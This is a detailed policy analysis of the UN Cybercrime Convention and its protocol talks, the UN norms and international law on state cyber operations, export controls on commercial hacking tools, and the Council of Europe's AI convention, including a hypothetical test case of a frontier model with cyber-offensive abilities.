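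Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* raises the possibility that another state could instead use the convention's clause on settling disputes to take Russia to the International Court of Justice. But states can opt out of that clause when they join, and the first three to ratify all did. Russia is also preparing reservations, according to a text published by the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh, so other states may well be unable to use the clause against it.

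Security researchers object specifically to Article 7. Its text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), makes it a crime to enter a system intentionally and "without right", even if the intruder neither causes nor intends harm. This could cover someone who tests a hospital's website without permission, finds a security flaw and reports it. The exemption for authorised testing in Article 11(2) applies only to the offence of making or possessing hacking tools, and it does not protect someone who had no authorisation.

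Defenders of the convention answer that Article 7(2) lets states limit the offence to intruders with dishonest intent, and that Article 53 suggests recognising the legitimate work of security researchers. Both provisions are optional. The Budapest Convention contains the same basic offence, so the risk to researchers is not new, but the UN convention could spread it to countries that have no tradition of leaving them alone.

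Journalists face a similar problem. A reporter who looks inside an exposed database or works with intercepted messages could fall under Article 7 or 8, and the convention contains no public-interest defence. Its supporters cite Article 6, which protects free expression, and Article 21(8), which lets states write their own defences. A stronger argument for the convention is that negotiators rejected the offences Russia proposed on extremism and misleading data, which would have threatened journalists much more directly.

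### The deadlock over observers

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the States Parties will oversee how governments carry it out. The drafting committee met in Vienna in January 2026 to write the conference's rules of procedure and failed. The dispute was over Rules 16 and 17, which cover the role of campaign groups, companies and academics.

Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, describes two proposed models for groups' access. The first gave automatic access to groups that already hold the UN's main accreditation for non-governmental organisations (ECOSOC consultative status) and broad access to others. The EU, other Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries preferred it. Supporters of the second model, which had much stricter vetting, included Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group, for which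 Egypt spoke.

Most of the compromises would have admitted the accredited groups automatically and let states object to the rest. They failed because states disagreed about the small working groups where much of the technical discussion takes place. Opponents said meetings between governments should be for governments, and also wanted limits on what observers could say, particularly in criticism of states. On the final day, the African Group formally rejected the last proposal from the chair, Brazil's ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, who said cybercriminals were "very happy with the result".

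Supporters of open access argue that governments cannot fight cybercrime alone, since private companies and outside experts have much of the knowledge they need. Tennant adds that closed working groups are a main reason the UN's review of its organised crime convention is failing. His organisation would gain from open rules, but the argument seems sound. If only governments can speak, and none may be criticised by name, it is hard to see how the conference would find out that a party was abusing its powers.

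A proposal from Mexico has since become the basis for informal talks. Anjum and Abdalla report that states still disagree about how long an observer's accreditation should last, when observers may speak, and whether they may name particular countries. The lack of rules does not legally prevent the convention from entering into force, but it gives hesitant governments a reason to wait.

### What might a protocol add?

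The committee meets again in Vienna on 18–29 January 2027, for what the United Nations lists as its first session to negotiate a draft protocol. These talks were part of the compromise reached in 2024. Russia would not give up its longer list of offences, so the resolution that adopted the convention also ordered negotiations on a protocol covering "additional criminal offences as appropriate".

Russia has already submitted a full draft. According to Anjum and Abdalla, it covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, statements about history, criminal uses of AI and encouraging suicide, and it has a catch-all clause for other intentional, unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. It would also expand electronic surveillance and undercover work online.

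China's list includes online gambling, intellectual property infringement and deliberately spreading false information with AI. China also suggests holding advertising, technical and payment companies liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. That would be a large change, because the convention's existing offences all require intent.

Other governments want a smaller protocol. Brazil has raised the issue of online violence against women and children, but warned against adding offences that lack broad agreement, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Nigeria and Ecuador also favour going ahead within limits. The United States calls work on a protocol premature because nobody has tested the convention in practice. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand are nearly as cautious. Britain would first ask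 whether the convention falls short, then whether other treaties leave a gap.

The governments that are cautious about new AI offences have the better case. The convention's offences do not depend on a particular technology, so Article 13 already covers fraud committed with a chatbot. A new offence of spreading false information, however, would punish what people say. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* makes the same point about extremism, which countries define in very different ways.

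No protocol can be adopted soon, because Article 62 requires the convention to have at least 60 parties before the conference of the parties can consider adopting one. That is 20 more than the convention needs to enter into force. The January session can therefore produce at most a draft.

Governments that dislike Russia's draft also face an awkward choice because of the 60-party rule. If the conference cannot reach consensus, Article 62 allows it to adopt a protocol by a two-thirds vote of the parties present. A government that stays out of the convention in protest would have no vote.

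### When could the convention take effect?

The United Nations' official record, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed 79 signatories in late July 2026. Overheid.nl listed another 16 by 25 September, bringing the total to 94 states and the European Union. Propp counted 96 signatories by early December. Only three states have ratified the convention: Qatar on 4 February, Azerbaijan on 15 April and Viet Nam on 17 April. Kazakhstan's president has signed a ratification law, according to РАПСИ's *Казахстан ратифицировал Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), but the ratification will count only once the government deposits it with the UN. The convention would then still be 36 short of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

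| | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Signed in October 2025; preparing to ratify with reservations |
| China | Signed in October 2025; not ratified |
| European Union | Signed in October 2025; has approved joining but not yet ratified |
| EU members | Two-thirds have signed; none has ratified |
| United States | Not signed |

In April a senior Russian senator told TASS that he expected Russia to ratify the convention by the end of 2026. In October the Russian prosecutor's office said only that domestic procedures were under way, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026).

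The EU is further along than its members. The European Parliament gave its consent by 497 votes to 91, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1347* (2026) followed on 4 June. But the EU's ratification will not count in addition to its members', so theirs matter more. heise online's *Unlimited Evidence Gathering* estimated that the members could provide well over half of the 40 ratifications needed if none backed out. Eighteen of the 27 had signed by late September, but Italy, Denmark and Finland were among those that had not.

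Signing has picked up since the spring. In May, Pavlova and colleagues wrote of "slowing momentum" and named India, Indonesia, Germany, Canada, Japan and Mexico among the major economies holding back. The first four have since signed. The UN's organised crime convention also needed 40 ratifications, and it took from December 2000 to September 2003 to enter into force. At that pace, the cybercrime convention would take effect around August 2028. The dispute over observers could delay it further, but it has more than 90 signatories and will probably take effect eventually.

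The absence of the United States will probably do more to limit the convention's usefulness than to hinder its entry into force. American officials say they are still reviewing the treaty, but they stayed on the sidelines in January 2026, and it faces strong domestic opposition. Pavlova and colleagues note that the United States and a handful of its allies have jurisdiction over most of the electronic evidence that investigators elsewhere need. Britain, Canada and Australia have signed, which helps, but a police force that wants records from an American company would still have to use the Budapest Convention or another agreement with Washington. The United States has also cut some of the training programmes that many developing countries hoped the new treaty would expand.

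## What rules apply when states themselves carry out cyber operations?

No treaty deals specifically with states hacking one another. The cybercrime treaties contain almost nothing about what a state's own spies and soldiers may do on foreign networks. General international law, above all the UN Charter, covers that conduct. This law is binding but vague about computers, because its drafters did not have them in mind. The 11 norms of 2015 address computers specifically, but they are voluntary. States have also added some confidence-building measures, such as a directory of contacts for incidents. UN documents refer to the law, norms and measures together as the framework for responsible state behaviour.

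### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998, and small groups of government experts did most of the early work. *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists what each of the early groups agreed. The first group, in 2004–2005, produced only a procedural report. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, "in particular the Charter of the United Nations", applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. Until then, a government could argue that cyberspace lay outside the Charter.

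UNIDIR (2026) considers the talks of July 2014 to June 2015 the most influential. The 20 experts, from countries including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, agreed on the 11 norms. The General Assembly then called on every state to be guided by their report. The next group ended in 2017 without a report, largely because its members disagreed about self-defence and the laws of war.

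The process split in 2018, when Russia and its allies secured an open-ended working group, which all UN members could join, and the United States and its allies secured another expert group. Both groups reached consensus in 2021. A second open-ended working group, led by Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, then continued alone until July 2025. By then many delegations mainly wanted to avoid another split. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Egypt gave this as a reason for accepting a final report that "deeply disappointed" it.

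### The eleven norms

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) labels the norms (a) to (k). They fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Norm | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | (f) | Do not damage other countries' critical infrastructure |
| Restraint | (k) | Do not harm other countries' emergency response teams, or use your own for attacks |
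| Territory and assistance | (c) | Do not knowingly let others use your territory for wrongful acts |
| Territory and assistance | (h) | Answer requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Territory and assistance | (d) | Cooperate against terrorists and criminals online |
| Security at home | (g) | Protect your own critical infrastructure |
| Security at home | (i) | Keep supply chains sound and try to stop the spread of malicious tools |
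| Security at home | (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of security flaws, and share remedies |
| General conduct | (a) | Cooperate to make the use of technology more stable and secure |
| General conduct | (b) | Weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| General conduct | (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |

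Under norm (f), the most important restraint, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or hinders the services that infrastructure provides to the public.

This wording leaves large gaps. Spying on a power company does no damage, so it falls outside the norm. Malware that an intruder plants in a power grid for possible later use arguably falls outside it too. The norm also applies only to activity that already breaks international law, so it depends on legal questions that states have not settled. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. El Salvador complained in 2025 that the working group's final report had dropped a previously agreed list of sectors: health, shipping, aviation, finance, energy and water.

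Norm (c) is that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for cyber operations that amount to "internationally wrongful acts". In law, these are breaches of international obligations by states. On a strict reading, then, the norm covers a foreign intelligence service that routes an attack through rented servers in another country, but not a ransomware gang working for itself. Under norm (h), states should respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity coming from their territory, including activity by such gangs, but only if the target is critical infrastructure.

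The norm on emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents, resembles the protection of medics in war. Other states must not interfere with the teams, and in return no state may use its own team as cover for an attack.

Nobody checks whether states comply, so a government can reaffirm norm (f) every year while its hackers prepare to break it. Gafoor proposed a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out each norm, but the working group did not adopt it in July 2025, partly because several states doubted that one list could suit every country. Meyer favours a peer review like the one at the UN Human Rights Council, where governments take turns having their records examined.

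### How does existing international law apply?

States agree that international law applies to cyber operations, but they disagree on how it applies. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the main rules in a few sentences each and leaves most of the detail for later. An intrusion into a power grid shows where the difficulties lie.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so a hack that made a power station explode would count as force, just as bombing it would. A blackout lasting a few hours is a harder case. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports no consensus on whether a cyber operation can be an "armed attack", which would entitle the victim to defend itself by force under Article 51.

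The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from interfering in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that such interference is unlawful when it is coercive. Threatening to black out a city unless the national government repeals a law would break the rule, but reading the energy minister's emails would not. States disagree about many cases in between, such as covert propaganda.

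Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is the most disputed of these rules in practice. France and many other countries hold that a cyber operation can be illegal because it violates sovereignty, even without force or coercion. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and does not by itself prohibit any cyber operation. On the British view, a foreign agency that secretly plants malware in the grid may break no rule of international law. Both sides can accept the final report's wording that conduct short of force "may, depending on the circumstances" be contrary to sovereignty or non-intervention. Most state hacking falls well short of force, so this disagreement leaves the legality of much of it uncertain.

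Due diligence concerns the countries that an attack starts from or passes through. The classic case is Corfu Channel (1949), which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. According to Digital Watch, most countries recognise this principle in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan regard it as a legal duty there, while Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that it is one yet.

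The final report records that the norms do not replace or alter states' legal obligations, so if a duty exists in customary law, repeating a version of it in a voluntary list does not abolish it. This weakens the doubters' argument from norm (c), which is that states would hardly have listed as voluntary something they already had to do.

Even as a legal duty, due diligence would require a state to make only reasonable efforts, and only if it knows about the harm. A state with little ability to monitor its networks may not know. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, by the European think tank interface, estimates that better detection would help states carry out nine of the 11 norms.

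To hold a state responsible for a cyber operation, the victim has to attribute the operation to it. A state answers for its own agencies, and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under the 2015 United Nations expert report, states must not use proxies for wrongful acts. Under the same report, tracing an attack to a country's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state, because attackers can rent or hijack servers almost anywhere. No international body rules on attribution. A government that is sure of its case can demand reparation or take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that are allowed in response to a wrong if they do not involve force.

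States also disagree about the laws of war, which protect civilians and hospitals, for example. The 2021 expert report noted that these laws apply only in armed conflict. Brazil and Australia regretted that the final report contained so little about them. Cuba objects to applying them to cyberspace, because this would mean "tacitly consenting to the possibility of armed conflict" there. That objection is hard to sustain, because the laws of war restrain fighting without approving of it, and the final report acknowledges that cyber operations have already played a part in conflicts in several regions.

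### Whom does a government call?

Confidence-building measures are practical steps that lower the risk of one state misreading another. States have agreed on eight voluntary measures for worldwide use. The most concrete is a directory of contact points, which the 2015 experts recommended and which opened on 9 May 2024. Governments nominate diplomats and technical specialists as contacts. If Country A sees an attack on its power grid coming from Country B, it can ask a contact there what is happening before it draws conclusions. This directory is separate from the contact points under the cybercrime treaties.

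The UN secretariat tests the directory with a "ping" message every six months, and in March 2025 Gafoor ran four days of simulated incidents. But some countries had still not named a contact by July 2025, and feedback from those that had was very mixed, according to Digital Watch. States also failed to agree on a standard template for messages. The final report says any template should be optional, so that filling in a form does not slow down an urgent call.

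EU Cyber Direct sees turning the directory into a working tool for crises as one of the Global Mechanism's most plausible early achievements. Russia also wants to improve the directory, so this may be one of the easier areas for progress. But a contact can only pass on what their government is willing to admit, so the directory is likely to be more useful when a government has nothing to hide, such as when criminals or a third country are using its networks.

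### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, all UN members meet for a week in plenary session, and smaller thematic groups meet for another week. A review conference is held in the fifth year, starting in 2030. It can change how the mechanism works, but it does not decide whether the mechanism continues. Only the plenary can take formal decisions, and it takes them by consensus.

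The structure is largely a Western design. France, with EU backing, proposed combining plenaries with working groups on practical problems. Russia wanted to make the existing working group permanent and hold all discussions in plenary. States settled on two thematic groups, one for specific security challenges and one for capacity-building (training and other help for countries with weak defences).

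Neither group is devoted to international law. Brazil wanted one that was, and Egypt called the omission "very alarming". According to interface, other delegations feared that such a group would give Russia a platform for its proposed treaty. Without one, delegations have to fit the disputes over sovereignty and due diligence into a one-week plenary alongside other topics.

The organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 dealt mostly with procedure. Members elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, to chair the mechanism for two years. Russia did not block her but expressed "deep disquiet" about how the UN's disarmament office had handled her candidacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The office had begun a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline, and Russia said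 nobody had discussed this with member states first.

The main dispute was about who would appoint the two co-facilitators of each thematic group. The co-facilitators steer the discussions and pass recommendations to the plenary. López planned to appoint them herself after consultations, pairing a developed country with a developing one. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* lists the EU, Britain, Japan, Egypt and Nigeria among her supporters. Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba insisted on consensus. Russia added that even an equal split would favour developed countries, which make up less than a fifth of the UN's members. Iran and Russia also contested the wording of one agenda item, and the session ended without agreement on either question.

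López settled most of this before the first substantive plenary on 20–24 July. She named Australia and Egypt to lead the security challenges group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the capacity-building group. Delegations adopted the agenda for both 2026 and 2027 without objection. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that Nicaragua and Venezuela still argued that members should have chosen the co-facilitators.

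China's delegate raised a deeper objection, arguing that consensus becomes "a certain kind of voting" if the chair can pick topics because they seem to have more support. The quotation comes from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. China has a point about the rules, but its approach would let any government keep a subject off the agenda. Kiribati, which has few diplomats to send, asked for a small number of concrete results and warned against losing the months before December to procedure.

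Of the 92 outside organisations that sought accreditation, 50 failed because at least one state objected, and states need not give a reason for objecting. Many of the 50 run networks, respond to incidents or research cyber threats. They may still be able to brief the thematic groups, whose meetings are informal, but Russia and Iran dispute how far the groups can involve outsiders.

At the first thematic meetings, on 7–11 December, the group on security challenges will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. The other group will discuss the basic capacities that states need to protect that infrastructure and carry out the framework.

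States have raised AI in these talks mainly as a threat and have not agreed on any rules for it. The 2025 report notes that large language models have made malicious activity easier, for example by generating malware, and stresses the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. At the July plenary, France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that said AI makes attackers more effective by automating the search for security flaws. Some speakers warned against duplicating the UN's separate work on AI.

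The December topics leave plenty of room for AI, and López is well placed to connect the two processes because she also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EU Cyber Direct expects them to run in parallel unless someone deliberately links them. It also notes that autonomous systems are hard to fit under norms written for human-directed conduct. Norms (c) and (f) are obvious examples, because they depend on what a state knows or intends.

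### Should there be a binding treaty?

Russia has long sought binding rules on state conduct. In 2015 it joined China and four Central Asian countries in proposing an international code of conduct, and it now promotes a UN convention on international information security. Its delegation pressed for binding agreements again in July 2026, according to NAIIS, a Russian information security association that supports the convention.

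Supporters of a treaty argue that the current arrangement lets governments choose which rules to take seriously. Cuba argues that binding obligations would close legal gaps and give all states a common understanding of how the law applies. NAIIS adds that a convention could help protect supply chains and stop the spread of malicious software. Egypt is open to a treaty but also supports more work on existing law.

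Most countries see no need for a new treaty, according to Digital Watch. Western governments argue that the UN Charter already binds all states, and that negotiating a new treaty would invite states to claim that no law applies until it is finished. They also fear that Russia would turn a treaty on hacking into one on controlling speech.

The Western side has the better argument on whether a treaty would work. Drafters would face the same disputes over sovereignty and self-defence that have prevented agreement on what existing law means, and they would also need a way to check for hidden malware. Russia's conduct also weakens its case for a treaty. The EU, the United States and Britain blamed it for the attack on the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, which cut off internet users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before the invasion. But the Western call to apply existing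 rules is persuasive only if governments will specify what those rules forbid, and countries with strong intelligence services, including Western ones, benefit from leaving that unclear.

Global Partners Digital (2025) calls international law arguably the most divisive issue in the working group. The group's final report only notes the possibility of "additional binding obligations, if appropriate". The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so it is very unlikely to start treaty negotiations. Russia could instead ask the General Assembly to launch them by majority vote, as it did with the cybercrime convention.

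### Commercial hacking tools and export controls

States can buy spyware and ways to exploit unpatched software flaws from companies instead of building their own hacking tools. The UN working group's final report warns that this market makes misuse and unintended escalation more likely. It also says that governments can use such tools lawfully and that any measures should not cut off developing countries. Smaller groups of states have gone further in two arrangements, neither of which is a treaty.

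Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024, bringing together governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments have endorsed. Under the code, states should set legal limits on their own use of commercial hacking tools and supervise it. They should also use export controls and their buying power against irresponsible sellers. Buying power is probably the most promising of these measures, because governments are the main customers for the most advanced spyware. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, did not sign the founding declaration.

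Since 1996 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, now 42 states including the United States and Russia, have agreed by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. Each government decides on individual licences under its own law. In 2013 members added to the lists equipment and software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or change how it runs. The controls cover the attacker's command system, for example, but not the program installed on the victim's phone.

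Security researchers protested that the 2013 wording could require them to get a licence before reporting a flaw to a company abroad. In 2017, members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. China and Israel are not members, although Israel bases its own controls on the Wassenaar lists. Updating the lists has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia can block any change.

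## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require of its parties?

The AI convention, which does not bind anyone yet, requires each party to keep the design and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its requirements are strictest for public authorities. For private companies, a party can either apply the same rules or take other measures, which may be voluntary. Most research and all national defence fall outside the treaty.

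The Council of Europe opened the AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention mostly sets aims and lets each party decide how to reach them, unlike the organisation's earlier Budapest Convention, which lists offences. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters wanted states to apply the human rights they already recognise to AI, and did not intend any provision to create new ones.

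Article 2 uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. This includes chatbots and programs that learn to score loan applicants, but not simple software that only follows rules written by people. The convention covers the whole "lifecycle" of a system, from design to retirement.

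### The general duties and principles

| Article | Subject | What a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human rights | Ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations |
| 5 | Democracy | Seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions or the courts, and seek to protect public debate |
| 7 | Dignity and autonomy | Respect both in relation to AI |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content |
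| 9 | Accountability | Ensure that someone answers for harm to rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| 10 | Equality | Take measures against discrimination and to overcome existing inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy | Ensure protection of privacy and personal data |
| 12 | Reliability | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable systems |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Consider allowing supervised test environments, which it is "called upon" to do |

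The convention's duties vary in strength. A party must "ensure" accountability but only "seek to ensure" that AI does not undermine its democratic institutions. Reliability, the principle closest to technical safety, has some of the weakest wording in the list.

Most of these articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already meet the requirement need not pass new ones. The measures can also be administrative guidance or court rulings. One party could carry out Article 8 with a statute that requires labels on AI-generated images, and another with instructions to its ministries. Both might comply, although their citizens would have very different protection.

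A party must carry out its obligations under the convention without discrimination and take account of the needs of children and people with disabilities. It must also promote digital skills and seek to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI.

### Remedies and notice to people affected

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to assess applications for housing support and turns a family down. Article 14 requires parties to take measures to document the relevant information about the system and give it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the family. The information must be enough for the family to contest the decision, and they must have an effective way to complain to the authorities.

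These duties apply only if the system could "significantly affect" human rights. The right to enough information to contest a decision also applies only if the system made or "substantially informed" that decision. Each party decides what these phrases mean, within the limits of its human rights obligations. A government could therefore argue that a system did not substantially inform a decision because it only sorted the files and an official decided.

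Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects people's rights. The convention's explanatory report gives the example of human review before or after the decision. It also suggests, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override. This is one of the few places where the drafters came close to addressing loss of control over an AI system, although they were writing about decisions that affect individuals.

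Parties must also seek to ensure, "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice. The duty is not meant to cover cases where the use of AI is obvious or where telling people would defeat its purpose, as in some police work.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that earlier drafts of the convention were firmer. The first drafts gave individuals a right to human review. A July 2023 draft still gave everyone a right to know that they were interacting with AI and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The final text replaces that right with a duty on states to seek to provide notice, and it drops the option of a human.

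### Risk management and the possibility of a ban

Article 16, the part most relevant to AI safety, requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is, apply repeatedly over a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. This testing can include giving independent auditors access to parts of the system.

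Each party can choose how to do this. It might sort AI systems into risk categories by law, as the EU does, or require the organisations that build and use them to make their own assessments. The convention has no risk categories. Its first draft, of June 2022, had provisions for "significant" and "unacceptable" risk, including outright bans on some systems, but the drafters had removed them by January 2023. Stoyanova could not document the reasons because the negotiations were confidential.

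Article 16(4) is all that remains of the bans. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party must consider a ban, but it decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it. The drafters thought that bans should be a response to unacceptable risks, and that governments should first consider whether milder measures would work, review any bans they impose and be able to lift them. The article covers "certain uses" of AI, so it does not require a government to consider whether a company should build a particular model.

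### Who checks compliance?

Each party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance with the convention (Article 26). The body must act independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. It can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority, or part of a government department if it is separate enough from the people it supervises.

The Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, oversees the convention internationally. Under Article 24, each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The conference will decide the format of the reports, and could make them more useful by asking every party the same detailed questions.

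The conference will have little power beyond that. It can make non-binding recommendations and help settle disputes in a consultative role. It has no inspectors or fixed schedule of meetings, and the convention does not send disputes to a court. The parties must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention entering into force. The UN cybercrime convention is already stuck at that stage, though the AI convention's likely parties have more in common with each other.

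A party can leave the convention at any time with about three months' notice.

### Which rules apply to private companies?

Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to AI activity by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other private AI activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare which of two methods it will use to do this, and it can change its declaration later.

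Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention's own principles and obligations to companies. In its declaration, published by Overheid.nl, the EU undertakes to "apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. The EU says it will do this through the AI Act and that other EU laws may contribute.

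Ukraine declared that it would "take other appropriate measures with respect to the activities of private entities". The declaration does not specify the measures, except to say that they will be consistent with the convention's object and purpose, which the treaty already requires.

These choices differ less in law than they appear to. Even a party that applies the treaty's principles to companies has wide discretion over how to do it, and Stoyanova finds the two methods hard to tell apart. The explanatory report expressly allows parties to use "administrative and voluntary measures" to carry out their duty regarding private actors. A government that wants to rely on company pledges therefore has a respectable legal argument, particularly if it has made a declaration like Ukraine's.

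The convention forbids reservations, except that a federal state may limit its obligations to fit its constitution, as long as the convention applies to its central government. Where its regions have the power to legislate, the central government must inform them of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. In practice, the declaration on companies gives governments much of the flexibility they might otherwise have sought through a reservation.

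The convention adds no separate rules for EU companies. The EU's 2024 decision to sign it, which Stoyanova quotes, provides for implementing it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The convention could still affect these companies if the EU wanted to weaken the AI Act, because the EU would have to keep enough protection to meet its treaty obligations. Those obligations are general, so how much protection they require would be debatable.

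### National security, defence and research

Article 3(2) lets a party exclude from the convention AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exclusion covers private companies as well as government agencies, so a firm that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service could fall under it. Excluded activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers "dual-use" systems, which have both security and other uses, when they are used for non-security purposes.

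The convention does not apply to national defence at all. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work, so the drafters had little room to include it.

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion is understandable for a university laboratory but harder to justify for frontier models, because some of the most important safety decisions come before release. According to the explanatory report, a system's design and development should "in principle" also comply once the system becomes available. This only partly solves the problem, because the company has already trained the model by then.

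### A test case: a model with dangerous cyber abilities

Suppose the convention has entered into force, and a company in a party's territory is training a frontier model on its own behalf, not the government's. The model can find flaws in other people's software and break into their networks with little human help.

During training, the research exclusion means the government has to do very little. It would have to act if the company's tests could interfere with human rights, for example if the model attacked a real hospital's network instead of a simulated one. Under Article 25(2), parties must also exchange relevant information about significant risks "as appropriate", including risks in research and the private sector. So a government that knew about the model might have a mild duty to warn the other parties. Article 25 does not require the company to tell the government about the model.

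Next, the company gives the model to its own engineers but not to customers. The convention does not define "made available for use". A party could reasonably decide that the phrase covers this step, since the engineers are using the model for real work, but a government that preferred not to intervene could decide that it does not.

The duties become clearer when the company puts the model on sale. Article 16 would require a party with a declaration like Norway's to adopt rules or other measures to make sure that someone assesses the danger, reduces it and keeps records. Testing before release would seem "appropriate" for such a model. The danger counts under the treaty because of its effects on people. Shutting down a hospital threatens patients' lives, and leaking its records invades their privacy. An attack on a voter register would harm democracy. Spying on a foreign ministry is harder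 to fit into the treaty's terms.

Even then, the convention sets no level of danger at which the company must stop, and it does not require a licence or protection of the model against theft. Article 12 mentions security, but the explanatory report discusses only the soundness and cybersecurity of the AI system itself, not its ability to attack others. Proposed treaties that limit training compute would go much further.

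If the party had made a declaration like Ukraine's, a voluntary testing agreement with the company might be enough. The party would still have to address the risk, so doing nothing would breach the convention. The other parties could then raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, but they could not force the party to act.

In the EU, the AI Act would impose much more specific duties on the company, independently of the convention. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cyber security.

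The party could also ban some uses of the model, such as selling automated break-ins as a service. But the convention has the least coverage of the customers most likely to want a powerful hacking tool. The party could invoke the national security exclusion if the buyer were its own intelligence agency, and the convention would not apply if the buyer were its army.

### Has the convention entered into force?

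The convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 Overheid.nl still listed only the EU's, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council. If the fifth ratification comes in December 2026, the convention will enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The European Parliament consented to the EU's ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May. The Council of Europe's website now lists the EU under "Parties", which is a little misleading because the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

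Of the 21 signatories, 15 are Council of Europe members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name. Australia, Mexico and several other countries that helped negotiate the convention can sign it but have not. Countries that did not help negotiate it, such as China and India, can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

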